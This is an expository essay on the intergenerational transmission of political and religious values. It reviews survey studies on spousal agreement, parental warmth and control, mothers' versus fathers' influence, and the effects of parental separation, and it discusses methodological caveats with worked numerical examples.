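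The test is indirect because Bisin, Topa and Verdier did not observe parents' efforts. They inferred parents' preferences from whom they married and what became of their children. A Jewish couple may pass on their religion more reliably than a Protestant couple because they try harder, as the model predicts, or because a minority is easier for a child to notice, as Bandura's theory would suggest. Both would raise t, so we cannot tell from a higher t alone which explanation is right.

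### Couples who agree from the start

If parents who agree pass on more of their values, whom people marry affects how closely children resemble their parents. Iyengar and colleagues compared the Michigan families of 1965 with two online surveys from 2015, one of 559 married couples and one of 530 parents and their children aged 18 to 27. The share of couples in the same party, counting independents as a party, rose from 73.2% to 81.5%, while the share pairing a Democrat with a Republican fell from 13.0% to 5.8%. Among 18.6 million couples in the 2014 voter file, all in states that register voters by party, 80.5% shared a party.

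The change is much larger among recently married people. When the students of 1965 were interviewed again in 1973, those with spouses had been married for at most eight years, and 54.3% of the couples agreed. In the 2014 file, 73.9% of couples whose younger spouse was 25 or 26 agreed. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from interviews and the second covers only registered voters, who probably care more about parties than other newlyweds do. But that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 20 points.

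Spouses could agree because they chose each other partly for their politics, because they grew alike after marrying, or because they live where nearly everyone supports one party. Iyengar and colleagues found most support for choice. Among couples who lived apart in 2014 but shared an address in 2016, 64.7% already had the same party before they moved in together, and 67.7% did afterward. Even in the most politically mixed zip codes, nearly 80% of couples agreed, so location made only a modest difference. The new couples matched more often on party than on level of education (56.0%). Some of them may have been dating in 2014 and already influenced each other, but the files don't record this.

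The timing of parents' agreement may matter to children as much as the amount. A child born to parents who already agree, and continue to, hears one side throughout childhood. The parents interviewed in 1965 had mostly been married for many years. If newlyweds of their generation agreed about as rarely as the newlyweds of 1973, many couples grew alike, or separated, while their children were growing up.

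The overall effect on transmission is easy to exaggerate. In the voter file, the rate of parent-child agreement is 85.6% when the parents agree with each other and 39.4% when they disagree. At those rates, increasing the share of agreeing couples from 73.2% to 81.5% would raise parent-child agreement by about four percentage points. In the surveys it rose by 5.6 points, from 68.6% to 74.2%, so greater agreement between spouses could explain a good part of the increase if the voter-file rates apply to those families. They may not, because couples who match on politics also tend to feel more strongly about it. In the 2015 survey, spouses who shared a party rated its presidential candidate 59 points above the other party's on a 100-point scale. In the few couples who paired a Democrat with a Republican, the gap was more than 30 points smaller. The children of couples who share a party may follow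 them because the parents agree, because the parents' views are strong, or both.

Children have also become much better at knowing their parents' party. Among pairs in which both parent and child identified with a party, 26% of children in 1965 mistook a Republican parent for a Democrat or the reverse, compared with 4% in 2015. More agreement between parents would make a parent's party easier to recognize, but so would the general hostility between the parties, which makes loyalties hard to keep private.

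Some researchers expect ideological matching between spouses to reinforce itself. Iyengar and colleagues cite simulations in which people who marry within their ideology have more extreme descendants, with most of the increase in polarization complete by the fifth generation. Five generations is a long time for people to keep choosing spouses this way, and only 41 years separate the newlyweds of 1973 from those of 2014.

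More Americans now grow up with parents of different faiths, or with one parent who has none, yet spouses have become more alike in their churchgoing and views of the Bible. The average correlation between spouses on these measures rose from .61 in 1965 to .86 in 2015. For example, a Methodist and a Catholic who both seldom go to church may agree about how much religion matters, even though their daughter grows up in a mixed-faith home.

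## Does a warm relationship make children more likely to adopt their parents' values?

Parents who agree with each other give their children one clear message, but a child who understands it may still not want to follow it. In Hatemi and Ojeda's study of party loyalty, closeness to a parent did not help children recognize that parent's party, but it made them more likely to support the party they believed the parent supported.

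Warmth could have this effect for several reasons. A girl who admires her mother may want to be like her, which psychologists call identification, or she may want her mother's approval. Close families probably spend more time together, so children hear more of what their parents think. A child who trusts her parents may also be more willing to listen when they explain why they believe something.

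These reasons lead to different predictions. If extra time together were the main reason, children who are close to their parents should know more about their parents' views, but they don't know more about which party their parents support. Children who mainly want approval should agree with their parents most while they live at home, and less after they leave. A daughter who identifies with her mother should still share her values at 40. If warmth makes children listen to their parents' reasons, it should matter most on subjects where parents give reasons, and less for voting, because many parents never explain their votes.

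### Grusec and Goodnow on discipline

A child has internalized a value when she holds it as her own and acts on it even when nobody is watching. Psychologists used to argue that this depends on how parents discipline their children, for example whether they reason with a child or use their power to punish. Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, proposed that it depends on whether the child perceives the parent's message accurately and then accepts it. Ojeda and Hatemi's model of party loyalty, published two decades later, has the same two steps.

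If a boy mocks a classmate's accent at dinner and his father takes away his phone, the boy may misread the message and think he was punished for being noisy. If he understands the message, Grusec and Goodnow expect him to accept it more readily when he considers his father's reaction appropriate, is motivated to accept his father's position, and feels that he arrived at the value himself.

Warmth most obviously affects a child's motivation to adopt a parent's values, though a boy who likes his father may also judge a punishment from him more kindly. Control can keep a child from feeling that a value is his own, because a boy who apologizes to get his phone back knows that he did it for the phone. An affectionate father may still leave his son no choice, so warmth and control can have separate effects.

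Grusec and Goodnow also pointed out that parents have goals besides agreement. They may want a child to move beyond their own position, or care more about the child's self-esteem than about agreement. In an interview with Frykholm (2013), *Families of faith*, the sociologist Vern Bengtson recalled a minister saying that mainline Protestants want people to think for themselves and see religious shopping as a sign of an active spiritual life. If the daughter of such parents becomes a Buddhist, survey researchers will classify this as a failure of transmission, though her parents may be pleased with her.

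*Beyond Cognition* (1994), a commentary in the same journal, argued that the model best suits middle childhood and adolescence, and suggested that researchers studying younger children look at processes such as emotional reactions to wrongdoing. The model describes conflicts over behavior, but few parents punish a child for preferring a different political party. Applying it to politics therefore means assuming that children accept or reject opinions in much the same way they accept or reject rules.

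### Close families and shared religion

The best-known evidence on warmth comes from Bengtson's Longitudinal Study of Generations, which began in Southern California and has followed families since 1970. It includes more than 3,500 people from 357 families of three or four generations. For the book *Families and Faith* (2013), Bengtson's team compared young adults with their parents in 1970 and again in 2005 on five measures: religious affiliation, how religious they said they were, attendance at services, literal belief in the Bible, and the importance they gave religion in public life.

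Saylor (2023), reviewing *Families and Faith* for the Christian ministry OneHope, reports that closeness made a marked difference on four of the five measures of similarity between parents and their young adult children. On three of them, young adults who felt close to their parents were twice as likely as the others to show a high level of similarity. The difference was larger for fathers, whom children resembled more than mothers when the relationship was close and less when it was distant. Bengtson told USC, the university where the study was based, that the importance of fathers' warmth was a surprise, and admitted to Frykholm that the study could not explain it.

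A Guideposts article gives a similar figure, reporting that children of close, loving parents are nearly twice as likely to share their parents' religious beliefs as children of distant ones. But Bengtson trusted belief least as a measure of religion. Agreement with specific statements of belief was the trait parents were least likely to pass on, and he doubted that a 19-year-old today would understand the statements written for the 1970 survey.

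A bigger problem is that the survey asked how close people felt to their father or mother "these days", at an age when many had already decided whether to stay in the family's religion. A daughter who stopped going to church at 20 and quarreled with her father about it will report a distant father, even if he was affectionate throughout her childhood. Saylor notes that young adults who have left the faith can feel alienated and withdraw from conversations with their parents. Leaving may therefore have caused some of the distance, which would explain part of the contrast between close and distant fathers. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to measure closeness before the children made that decision.

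Bao et al. (1999), in *Perceived parental acceptance as a moderator of religious transmission*, studied 407 families in rural Iowa, whose children were still adolescents, to test whether a parent's religious beliefs and practices had more influence on children who felt accepted by that parent. Both parents influenced sons and daughters. Among adolescents who saw the parent as accepting, mothers had more influence than fathers, especially over sons. This contradicts Bengtson on which parent's warmth matters more, but both studies link warmth to stronger religious influence. Neither sample represents the United States as a whole, and differences between rural Iowa and Southern California may explain some of the disagreement.

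If warmth works as a moderator, it can only strengthen the transmission of values the parents already hold. Suppose that both generations' churchgoing is scored from 0 to 10, and that warmth raises the slope between their scores from .3 to .6. Warmth then adds 3 points to the churchgoing of a child whose parents score 10, and nothing to that of a child whose parents score 0. Warmth is sometimes confused with a religious influence of its own, as when *Patience May Be Rewarded*, Christianity Today's review of Bengtson's book, treats the quality of the relationship as more important than the parents' piety.

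This reading fits Bengtson's finding that nonreligious parents and their children were also more similar when their relationship was warm. It also fits the sociologist Scott Myers's 1996 finding that parental support helped parents pass on their religiosity. However, Guideposts quotes Myers as calling parents' own religiosity "the primary influence" on that of their adult children.

Warmth also explains differences between families better than it explains change over time. In Bengtson's data, 70% of evangelical parents in 1970 had young adult children in the same tradition, and 62% did in 2005. Over the same period, according to Religion Watch (2013), the figure fell by more than 27 percentage points for mainline Protestants and by 41 for Catholics. For warmth to explain this difference, it would have to have fallen much more among Catholic parents than among evangelical parents, which seems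 unlikely.

### Close families and shared politics

In 1965 the Michigan researchers Jennings and Niemi asked students and their parents how close they felt to each other, what they disagreed about and whether they had been getting on better or worse over the past few years. They then scored each parent-child pair by how far apart their political answers were. Closeness explained little of the variation in these scores, although the researchers had expected students who felt close to a parent to be more open to that parent's politics. The result was the same whether the parent or the child reported the closeness, and for mothers and fathers and sons and daughters alike.

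Closeness may still matter despite this result. The same analysis found no effect of household politicization, but later work on these families did find one for party identification. In the 1968 version, Jennings and Niemi suggested that students and parents may not have described their families accurately, which would hide a real difference. Few families in the sample were in open conflict, too. Over three fifths of the students reported no important disagreement with their parents, and more than four fifths thought their parents had about the right amount of influence over them.

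Tedin's two studies also had different results. In *The Influence of Parents on the Political Attitudes of Adolescents*, Tedin (1974) questioned recent high-school graduates and found that parents' influence depended strongly on how much an issue mattered to the parent and how accurately the child perceived the parent's view. Family interaction had little or no effect. In the 1980 study, adolescents who were oriented toward their parents rather than their friends agreed with their parents more. Neither family interaction nor orientation toward parents is quite the same as warmth, since a family may spend a lot of time together without much affection, and a boy may love his parents but still look to his friends for political opinions.

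The largest political test comes from Europe. *Intergenerational transmission of left-right ideology* (Weiss, 2023) analyzed 4,193 parent-child pairs from a survey of people aged 18 to 35 in 11 countries, including Germany, Denmark and Turkey. Both generations placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and the average gap between parent and child was 1.71 points.

The young adults also answered yes or no to statements about how the parent had treated them. One statement about warmth was that the parent had tried to comfort and encourage them when things went badly. One about autonomy support, which means encouraging a child's independence, was that the parent had let them choose their own direction in life. The table shows how much larger or smaller the gap between parent and child is for those who said yes to every statement on a subject than for those who said no to all of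 them. Negative numbers mean a smaller gap for those who said yes, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Child's report | All parents | Mothers | Fathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | -.55* | -.43* | -.70* |
| Autonomy support | -.49* | -.30* | -.73* |
| Control | +.30* | +.41* | +.10 |

By these estimates, the gap would be about 2.2 points for a child who reported no warmth and 1.6 for one who reported it on every question. But few children reported no warmth. The average warmth score was .84 out of 1, and a difference of one standard deviation changes the gap by only .13 points on the 11-point scale. The survey may also have missed many of the coldest relationships, because the young adults had to supply their parents' contact details. Weiss acknowledges that they may have chosen the parent they felt closer to.

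The size of the gap is also an imperfect measure of influence, because it depends on where the parent stands. If children picked their positions at random, they would be an average of 2.7 points from a parent at the center (5) and 5 points from a parent at the far left (0). Warm parents would therefore seem more influential if they tended to be more moderate. Weiss adjusted for the child's age, marital status and education, the family's finances and whether the parent was an immigrant, but not for the parent's own position. Testing whether the child's position changes more with the parent's when the relationship is warm would deal with this problem.

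### Is warmth more important for religion?

The findings on religion are more consistent than those on politics, but nobody has shown that the effect is larger. Bengtson's "twice as likely" and Weiss's .13 points can't be compared directly, since one describes the chance of being very similar and the other a distance on a scale. In Ojeda and Hatemi's data, the odds ratio linking the mother's perceived party to the child's own party also roughly doubled between the least and the most supported children, which is a sizable difference given that warmth supposedly matters little for politics.

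If warmth does matter more for passing on religion than for passing on politics, one plausible reason is that families practice religion together. A boy who dislikes his father has a reason to dislike going to services with him, but he can support his father's party without spending any time with him. Parents may also care more about passing on their religion than their politics. A child who likes his parents then has a reason to please them by sharing their faith, but no such reason to adopt their politics if they don't care how he votes.

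But reverse causation may also inflate the religious results more than the political ones. Worshipping together can bring a family closer, and leaving the faith can drive it apart. Politics seldom divided families this way in 1965. Of the 38% of students who reported important disagreements with their parents, fewer than 15% said that these concerned political or social matters, so fewer than 6% of all students were in a serious political dispute at home. If political disagreement did so little harm to family relationships, it could hardly explain a link between closeness and political agreement. It may do more harm in a more polarized country, and closeness would then predict political agreement more strongly even if warm parents were no more persuasive than before.

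Religious organizations also have a practical reason to support research on warmth, because they want to advise parents. The Institute for Family Studies' *Passing the Torch* (2026), for example, ends with recommendations for parents and pastors, and puts strong marriages and parent-child relationships near the top of its list for parents. Political parties have little use for such advice. Religious organizations' interest helps explain why researchers have looked for the effect more often in religion, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

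The fairest comparison between religion and politics would use the same families and the same measure of closeness for both. The 1965 Michigan interviews covered both subjects, so they provide material for this comparison. If closeness predicted agreement about the Bible but not about school integration in those families, it would be much harder to attribute the contrast to differences between studies.

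### Does pressure drive children away?

A parent can be both warm and strict, so researchers need to measure warmth and control separately. Saylor reports that Christian Smith and Amy Adamczyk found in *Handing Down the Faith* (2021) that authoritative parents are the best at passing on religion. These parents set high standards, but are also warm and communicate well. Authoritarian parents, who demand a lot with little warmth, do worse, as do permissive parents, who may be affectionate but ask for little. If that is right, affection alone is not enough, and high expectations do no harm when parents are also affectionate.

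An older political study offers similar evidence. According to Jennings and Niemi, Middleton and Putney found in 1963 that college students perceived greater political differences from their parents if they felt emotionally estranged from them, or thought their parents' discipline had been too strict or too lax. But the students reported their parents' views as well as their own, so those who resented their parents may have exaggerated the differences.

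The European results for control are about something narrower than strict rules. Weiss's measure, whose wording appears in *Intergenerational transmission of left-right ideology*, has only two statements: that the parent blamed the child for other family members' problems, and that the parent "always tried to change how I felt or thought about things". Political disagreement could itself lead a child to agree with the second statement. A socialist whose conservative father argues with him at every visit would probably agree with it, but the same father would have nothing to argue about with a conservative son. Weiss also tested warmth, autonomy support and control in separate models, so the results don't show whether control makes a difference among equally warm parents.

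Control had a detectable link with the gap for mothers but not for fathers. That contrast is also uncertain, because the margins of error overlap (.13 to .70 for mothers and -.17 to .38 for fathers).

Bengtson's interviews suggest that religious parents can drive their children away from the faith by pushing too hard. Some young adults who had rejected their parents' faith described religion at home as "too much of a good thing", and some said their parents had shoved it down their throats. Bengtson called these people rebels and found that their parents were often much more fervent than their grandparents. Others, whom Bengtson called prodigals, left but later returned. Their parents had stayed warm and affirming, given them considerable freedom to make decisions, and consistently practiced and discussed the faith when their children were young.

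These stories can't show how often pressure backfires, because they come only from people who left their parents' faith. If 30 children left the faith in 100 homes where parents pushed religion hard, and 40 left in 100 homes where parents didn't, the 30 would still have bitter stories about pressure, even though pressure went with fewer departures. In the Pew survey, 82% of people from the most religious homes kept their childhood religion, which also suggests that a great deal of religion at home doesn't repel most children.

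It is also uncertain whether the parents' pressure or the child's reluctance came first. In the passage Saylor quotes, Bengtson describes highly religious parents who pushed "their resistant children" to take part. A girl who already enjoys church doesn't need pushing, so parents put the most pressure on the children who were most likely to leave anyway. Grusec and Goodnow's account gives good reason to think that pressure makes these children even more likely to leave, because a girl who goes to church under threat has trouble seeing her faith as her own. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare equally reluctant children whose parents responded differently.

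### Good and bad memories of religion

In 2025 Alper and colleagues asked Americans whether their childhood experiences with religion had been mostly positive, mostly negative, some of both, or neither. Among people raised in a religion, 84% of those with mostly positive experiences still identified with it, compared with 24% of those with mostly negative ones. This 60-point gap is much larger than the 35-point gap between people from the most and least religious homes. Of those with mostly negative experiences, 69% now had no religion and 7% had joined another.

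The figures are only indirect evidence about warmth at home, because people with loving parents can still have had a bad experience of religion. A boy might have had a cruel Sunday-school teacher, or been bored for an hour every week. Among people who had left their childhood religion, 32% said that scandals involving clergy or religious leaders were an extremely or very important reason for leaving.

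Alper and colleagues point out that leaving the faith can also make a religious childhood seem worse in hindsight. Someone who has left can use bad memories to explain the decision to themselves and their family.

An invented example shows how large a gap hindsight alone could create. Suppose that 100 people grew up in a religion, that half had good experiences and half had bad ones, and that this made no difference to whether they stayed. In each half, 30 stay and 20 leave. Years later, 10 of the stayers with bad experiences remember them as good, and 10 of the leavers with good experiences remember them as bad. A survey would find 50 people with good memories, of whom 40 stayed, and 50 with bad memories, of whom 20 stayed. Retention would appear to be 80% after a good experience and 40% after a bad one, although the true figure is 60% for both. Even this much misremembering produces a gap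 of only 40 percentage points, so memory would have to be very unreliable to explain the full 60-point gap.

Another problem, besides memory, is that many people leave their religion before their childhood is over. Of those raised in a religion who now have none, 53% say they left before they turned 18. A 15-year-old who has stopped believing, but whose parents still take her to church every week, will have a bad experience of religion because she no longer believes. Even if she remembers that experience accurately at 40, it was not the reason she left.

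## Do mothers or fathers have more influence?

Paul Lazarsfeld's team, which studied American voters in the 1940s, considered the father the main political influence in the household. In 1966, Jennings and Niemi described the belief that husbands and fathers dominate in politics as part of the "common lore". Their Michigan interviews were well suited to testing this belief because they had chosen at random which parent to approach.

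| Pairs in 1965 | Mother and daughter | Mother and son | Father and daughter | Father and son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point on the party scale | 38% | 29% | 32% | 32% |
| Same point or one step away | 69% | 63% | 70% | 66% |
| Same level of cynicism about government | 22% | 22% | 24% | 20% |

Students matched their fathers no more often than their mothers. Mother-daughter pairs shared a party position most often, and their nine-point lead over mother-son pairs is larger than chance would usually produce. But father-daughter pairs agreed just as often as mother-daughter pairs if near matches are counted, and Jennings and Niemi concluded that the sex of parent and child made almost no difference.

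Jennings and Kenneth Langton then examined families in which the parents disagreed, in *Mothers versus Fathers* (1969). Students in these families sided with their mothers at least as often as with their fathers, contrary to what would be expected if fathers had more influence. Van Ditmars reports in *Political socialization, political gender gaps and the intergenerational transmission of left-right ideology* (2023) that Jennings and Langton also found a modest tendency for children to share the party of their same-sex parent, mainly among mothers and daughters.

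The old expectation that fathers would have more influence may have failed partly because American wives were more political than people assumed. *The Division of Political Labor Between Mothers and Fathers* (Jennings and Niemi, 1971) found that middle-aged husbands and wives had roughly equal political resources and paid similar attention to politics. But fathers don't seem to have more influence even where they are more political. *Political equality within the household* (Boonen, 2016) found that Belgian fathers were still more engaged in politics than mothers, yet both parents had equal influence on their children's choice of party.

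### Why one parent might matter more

If influence came from political knowledge or status, the more political parent, traditionally the father, would have more influence on both sons and daughters. If it came from time spent with the child, mothers would have more influence on both, and their advantage would probably be greatest when the children are young. Some researchers add that mothers rely more on conversation, which may make their views easier to learn.

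Bandura and other psychologists have argued for same-sex modelling, in which children pay particular attention to the parent of their own sex. Daughters should then take after their mothers and sons after their fathers. A study that combines sons and daughters could miss this pattern because the two tendencies would cancel out. If the sample contained more daughters, mothers would seem to have more influence in general.

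To distinguish these explanations, researchers need data on all four pairings of mother or father with son or daughter. They also need data from both parents in each family to separate their influences.

### Left and right in Germany and Switzerland

Van Ditmars used German and Swiss household panels, which interview several members of the same family. The sample included 2,802 German and 2,025 Swiss respondents under 36 whose mother and father had also answered. Everyone placed themselves on a political scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). In Germany, children's positions correlated at .30 with their mothers' and .26 with their fathers'. In Switzerland, the correlations were .42 and .40.

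The next table shows how often children were on the same political side as a left-wing or right-wing parent. The last column gives the share of these parents whose spouse was also on their side. The shares for mothers were calculated from the published counts.

| Parent | Children on the parent's side | Spouses on the parent's side |
|---|---|---|
| German left-wing mothers | 53% | about 60% |
| German left-wing fathers | 51% | 59% |
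| German right-wing mothers | 39% | about 60% |
| German right-wing fathers | 34% | 41% |
| Swiss left-wing mothers | 67% | about 55% |
| Swiss left-wing fathers | 71% | 71% |
| Swiss right-wing mothers | 59% | about 70% |
| Swiss right-wing fathers | 51% | 39% |

Right-wing mothers seem to pass on their views more successfully than right-wing fathers in both countries, but they were also more likely to have a spouse who shared those views. Women in these samples were, on average, to the left of men, so a right-wing woman usually had a right-wing husband, while most right-wing men had a wife in the center or on the left. Among left-wing Swiss parents, fathers were more likely than mothers to have a spouse who shared their views, and they also passed those views on more successfully.

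Having a spouse on the same political side as the parent raised the chance that the child would also take that side by 14 to 17 percentage points in Germany and 18 to 21 in Switzerland. At those rates, support from spouses would account for about three points of the five-point gap between right-wing mothers and fathers in Germany, and about six points of the eight-point gap in Switzerland.

Van Ditmars therefore put both parents into one equation. The figures below show how far each condition moves the child along the 11-point scale. The figures for parents are relative to a parent in the center, and minus signs mean a move to the left.

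| Condition | Germany | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Mother on the left | -.59 | -.93 |
| Father on the left | -.33 | -.87 |
| Mother on the right | +.43 | +.66 |
| Father on the right | +.26 | +.53 |
| Child is a daughter | -.46 | -.66 |

The mother's figure is larger than the father's in all four comparisons, but only the German difference for left-wing parents is statistically significant. A German child with a left-wing mother and a right-wing father would stand .33 points to the left of a child of two centrists (-.59 + .26). If the parents swapped positions, the child would stand .10 points to the right. The swap would move a German child by .43 points and a Swiss child by .19. In each country, this is less than the difference between a son and a daughter.

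There was little sign that children modelled themselves on the parent of their own sex. Swiss daughters were about five percentage points more likely than Swiss sons to be on their mother's side, but sons were no more likely than daughters to be on their father's side in either country. When the parents disagreed, children did not lean toward the parent of their own sex.

Daughters were further left than sons in almost every kind of family. Sons were about equally likely to share a left-wing or a right-wing parent's position, but daughters were much less likely to share a right-wing parent's position than a left-wing parent's, especially in Germany. German daughters were on average in the center or on the left even when both parents were right-wing. Swiss daughters were on the right only when both parents were.

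Van Ditmars concludes that left-wing parents have an advantage in passing on their ideology to daughters. That is true if success means that the daughter ends up on her parents' side, but it doesn't show that right-wing parents have less influence. Suppose that every daughter stands one point to the left of where she would have stood as a son, on a scale where 5 is the centre. A left-wing couple's daughter would be at 3 instead of 4 and still count as left-wing, while a right-wing couple's daughter would be at 5 instead of 6 and no longer count as right-wing. Both couples would still have moved their daughter equally far from where she would be without their influence.

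The regressions mostly fit this simple shift. The one possible exception is Germany, where having a right-wing mother rather than a centrist one moved sons .53 points to the right but daughters only .12. A difference this large between sons and daughters would occur by chance between 5% and 10% of the time, and in the Swiss estimates right-wing mothers moved daughters more than sons.

Something outside the home is probably moving these daughters to the left. Van Ditmars suggests public attention to gender equality as one reason. In the United States, the Survey Center on American Life points to young women's friendships and the growing importance of abortion to them. Two thirds of young women have close friends who are gay or lesbian, compared with about half of young men, so a Republican father's daughter may hear more arguments against his party than his son does.

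### Attitudes toward women's roles

Same-sex modelling should be easiest to find on subjects that concern men and women differently. Filler and Jennings tested this in *Familial Origins of Gender Role Attitudes*, using the third generation of the Michigan study. They matched the 1997 answers of 301 daughters and 232 sons with those of both parents. The table gives the correlations for five attitudes about women and equality, with party identification for comparison.

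| Subject | Mother and daughter | Mother and son | Father and son | Father and daughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal role for women in business and government | .34 | .19 | .25 | .21 |
| Feelings toward the women's movement | .41 | .22 | .23 | .19 |
| Feelings toward Hillary Clinton | .49 | .31 | .35 | .38 |
| Whether the push for equal rights has gone too far | .25 | .14 | .25 | .15 |
| Whether mothers should stay home with young children | .28 | .25 | .25 | .25 |
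| Party identification | .50 | .47 | .46 | .45 |

Mothers and daughters were the most alike on nearly every subject. The exception was whether the push for equal rights had gone too far, on which fathers and sons were just as alike. All the pairings were about equally alike on the question about stay-at-home mothers, although it concerns women's roles as directly as the others. Filler and Jennings note that this question was the least political of the five and the closest to everyday family life, where every child could see what the parents did.

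The same-sex pattern becomes clearer when one equation includes both parents, along with income, education, religious belief and other background factors. Averaged over the five attitudes, a difference between mothers of the full length of the scale predicted a difference between their daughters of .27 of its length, compared with .12 for the same difference between fathers. For sons, the figures were .22 for the father and .13 for the mother. The contrast was greatest for the women's movement, where a daughter's opinion was linked to her mother's (.32) but had almost no link to her father's (.02) when both parents were included.

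Mothers and daughters may be the most alike partly because women have more settled opinions on these subjects. Settled opinions produce more consistent answers, which would raise the correlation between mothers and daughters even if they had no special influence on each other. But this doesn't explain the similarity between fathers and sons, who should then be the least alike, with the mixed pairs in between. Fathers and sons averaged .27 on the five attitudes, slightly above mothers and sons (.22) and fathers and daughters (.24).

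The pattern largely disappears on other subjects. Filler and Jennings also report correlations for 13 attitudes unrelated to gender, such as views on marijuana and the military. These average about .20 for mothers and daughters, .21 for mothers and sons, .21 for fathers and sons, and .16 for fathers and daughters. If children generally copied the parent of their own sex, the mother-daughter average should be higher than the mother-son average.

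A father's influence on his daughter also seems to depend more on conditions at home. The average correlation between father and daughter was .14 when the parents disagreed about women's roles, compared with .43 when they agreed. Parents and children were generally more similar in families that talked more about politics, but the difference was statistically significant in only three cases, all involving fathers and daughters. One possible explanation is that daughters pick up their mother's views on these subjects without much discussion, but learn their father's only if he voices them or their mother shares them.

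In an experiment, Morell (2024) gave a national sample of American teenagers a statement attributed to a family member. The statement shifted young men's support for women's rights but not young women's, and statements from other authority figures had no effect on either group. Young women may already have firmer views. If so, a mother's influence on her daughter would have to build up over years, and a single sentence in a survey would not reproduce it.

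### Which parent matters at what age?

Most studies compare mothers and fathers at one point in a child's life. *Young Citizens' Party Support* (Fitzgerald and Bacovsky, 2024) used a long-running German household panel to predict 18-year-olds' party support from their parents' preferences at the time and in earlier years. Mothers had the dominant influence during childhood, but the two parents' influence was more even in late adolescence. Mothers were also more likely than fathers to pass on support for center-left parties.

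This fits the idea that time spent together matters. Young children usually spend more time with their mothers, and may become more interested in what their fathers say about politics as they grow older. It also fits the larger figure for left-wing German mothers in van Ditmars's regressions. But both studies use German household panel data, and probably many of the same families, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

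The age at which parents influence their children's politics is hard to establish because most parents' own politics change little. If a mother supported the Social Democrats when her son was eight and still does when he is 18, his support for the party could reflect her influence at either age. Researchers can tell which years mattered only from parents who changed their minds. Suppose a mother switched from the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats when her son was 14. If he is a Christian Democrat at 18, he has followed her earlier preference. But parents who change their views may give weaker cues than others, so the ages at which they influence their children may not be typical.

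The finding also raises a puzzle about the Michigan students, who were about 18 in 1965. If mothers have more influence in childhood and neither parent has more later, mothers should still be ahead when the child turns 18, unless later influence overrides earlier influence. But the Michigan mothers were not clearly ahead. American fathers may have had more influence on young children than German fathers did decades later, or the mother's early lead may be too small for a survey of that kind to detect.

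### Religion

Mothers have a clearer advantage in religion. Filler and Jennings cite a 1965 study of three-generation families in which Aldous and Hill found that religious affiliation passed more consistently through mothers and grandmothers than through fathers and grandfathers, for both sons and daughters. In Pew Research Center's survey of people whose parents had different religious identities, 48% shared their mother's identity and 28% shared their father's.

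That 20-point gap could be misleading if mothers in mixed homes tended to belong to the group that children more readily join. The rates for particular pairings make this unlikely. Children of a Protestant and an unaffiliated parent sided with the Protestant by 56% to 34%, so if the Protestant were always the mother, mothers would lead by 22 points in these homes without having any special influence. In homes that pair a Catholic with a Protestant or an unaffiliated parent, the same pattern would give mothers a lead of no more than 10 points. Mothers' affiliations could therefore explain the full 20 points only if nearly all mixed homes had a Protestant mother and an unaffiliated father.

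Mothers' greater influence may have come partly from raising children alone after a separation. Mothers may also have been more devout than fathers, in which case the difference would be due to devotion rather than to being a mother. A fairer comparison would match mothers and fathers who were equally religious.

The parent who does more of the religious teaching is not necessarily the one whose beliefs matter more to the child, so asking families who does the teaching doesn't establish which parent has more influence. Two Methodists may agree that the mother will handle bedtime prayers and Sunday school, but their son may keep going to church because his father always went. If the mother stopped teaching, the father might also take over. Researchers can tell which parent a child follows only in families where the parents' beliefs differ.

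### Why the studies disagree

Which attitude a study measures explains more of the disagreement between findings than which country it covers. Van Ditmars cites earlier research that found same-sex patterns for right-wing extremist attitudes in Germany and for party preferences in the Netherlands, but none for left-right position in Germany. Since German families produced both results, country can't be the whole explanation. The same-sex pattern is clearest for attitudes about women, while mothers' lead over fathers is clearest for religion.

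Mothers and fathers already had close to equal influence in the Michigan data of 1965, when wives did far more of the childcare. Van Ditmars suggests that mothers no longer stand out because couples now share housework and childcare more equally. That may be true of some families, but given the 1965 result, historical change explains less than one might expect.

Methods account for some of the remaining disagreement. An earlier study of the German panel concluded that mothers had more influence on party support, while van Ditmars found only a partial lead for mothers on left-right position in the same survey. Dooley, Tiruneh and Howard (2021), in *What Determines the Liberal-Conservative Orientations of College Students*, also report that mothers had more influence, based on up to 889 students at one university in Arkansas and one in Illinois. They surveyed students rather than parents, so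 a student who felt closer to her mother might have projected her own politics more onto her mother than her father.

Researchers' choice of which parent to interview can also bias a comparison. Although the Michigan researchers chose parents at random, about 56% of those they interviewed were mothers, mainly because more mothers than fathers were raising children alone. The mother-child pairs therefore included more one-parent homes. Interviewing both parents in every family avoids this problem but excludes one-parent families from the study.

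Surveys that question only mothers, such as the 2006–08 study that Ojeda and Hatemi used, can't show which parent has more influence. Suppose that mothers had no influence on their children's party, that fathers' and children's parties correlated at .50 because of the father's influence, and that spouses' parties correlated at .80. Mothers' and children's parties would still correlate at .50 × .80, or .40. A researcher with only the mothers' answers would mistakenly attribute that correlation to the mothers' influence.

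The same problem weakens the evidence that mothers and fathers have equal influence on their children's choice of party. The four correlations for party in 1997 ranged only from .45 to .50, but they would be similar whichever parent mattered more, because husbands and wives usually support the same party. As American couples become more alike politically, fewer children have to follow one parent rather than the other.

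## What changes when parents divorce or remarry?

Married parents usually think alike and live together, so it is hard to tell which of them a child is following. After a divorce, one parent, usually the father, sees much less of the child, and if the mother remarries, a man unrelated to the child moves in. Divorce and remarriage therefore give researchers a rare chance to see how much transmission depends on living together.

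Much of the research on divorce is about whether it changes what children believe, rather than how strongly their beliefs correlate with their parents'. If being short of money after a divorce moved every child one point to the left, for example, children of divorce would be more left-wing than others, but their beliefs would correlate just as strongly with their parents'.

### Children who lean left and vote less

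Adults whose parents separated are slightly further left politically than other adults. In *Political socialization, parental separation, and political ideology in adulthood*, van Ditmars and Bernardi (2023) analyzed 17,419 people in 19 European countries and found a gap of .19 on a 10-point scale, about the same as the gap between men and women. The gap shrank to .12 after they controlled for a religious upbringing, money problems at home and living with only the mother at age 14.

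Left-wing and less religious couples are more likely to divorce, so their children may lean left because they inherited their parents' views. Van Ditmars and Bernardi tested this with 2,984 Swiss adults under 35 whose mothers had answered the same survey. Children of separated parents were .32 points further left than other children on a scale from 0 to 10, and accounting for the mother's own position reduced the gap only to .30. Separation, or something else about families that separate, is therefore associated with left-wing views beyond what the mother's position explains. But van Ditmars and Bernardi do not report testing whether children of separated mothers follow their mothers' views more or less closely than other children do.

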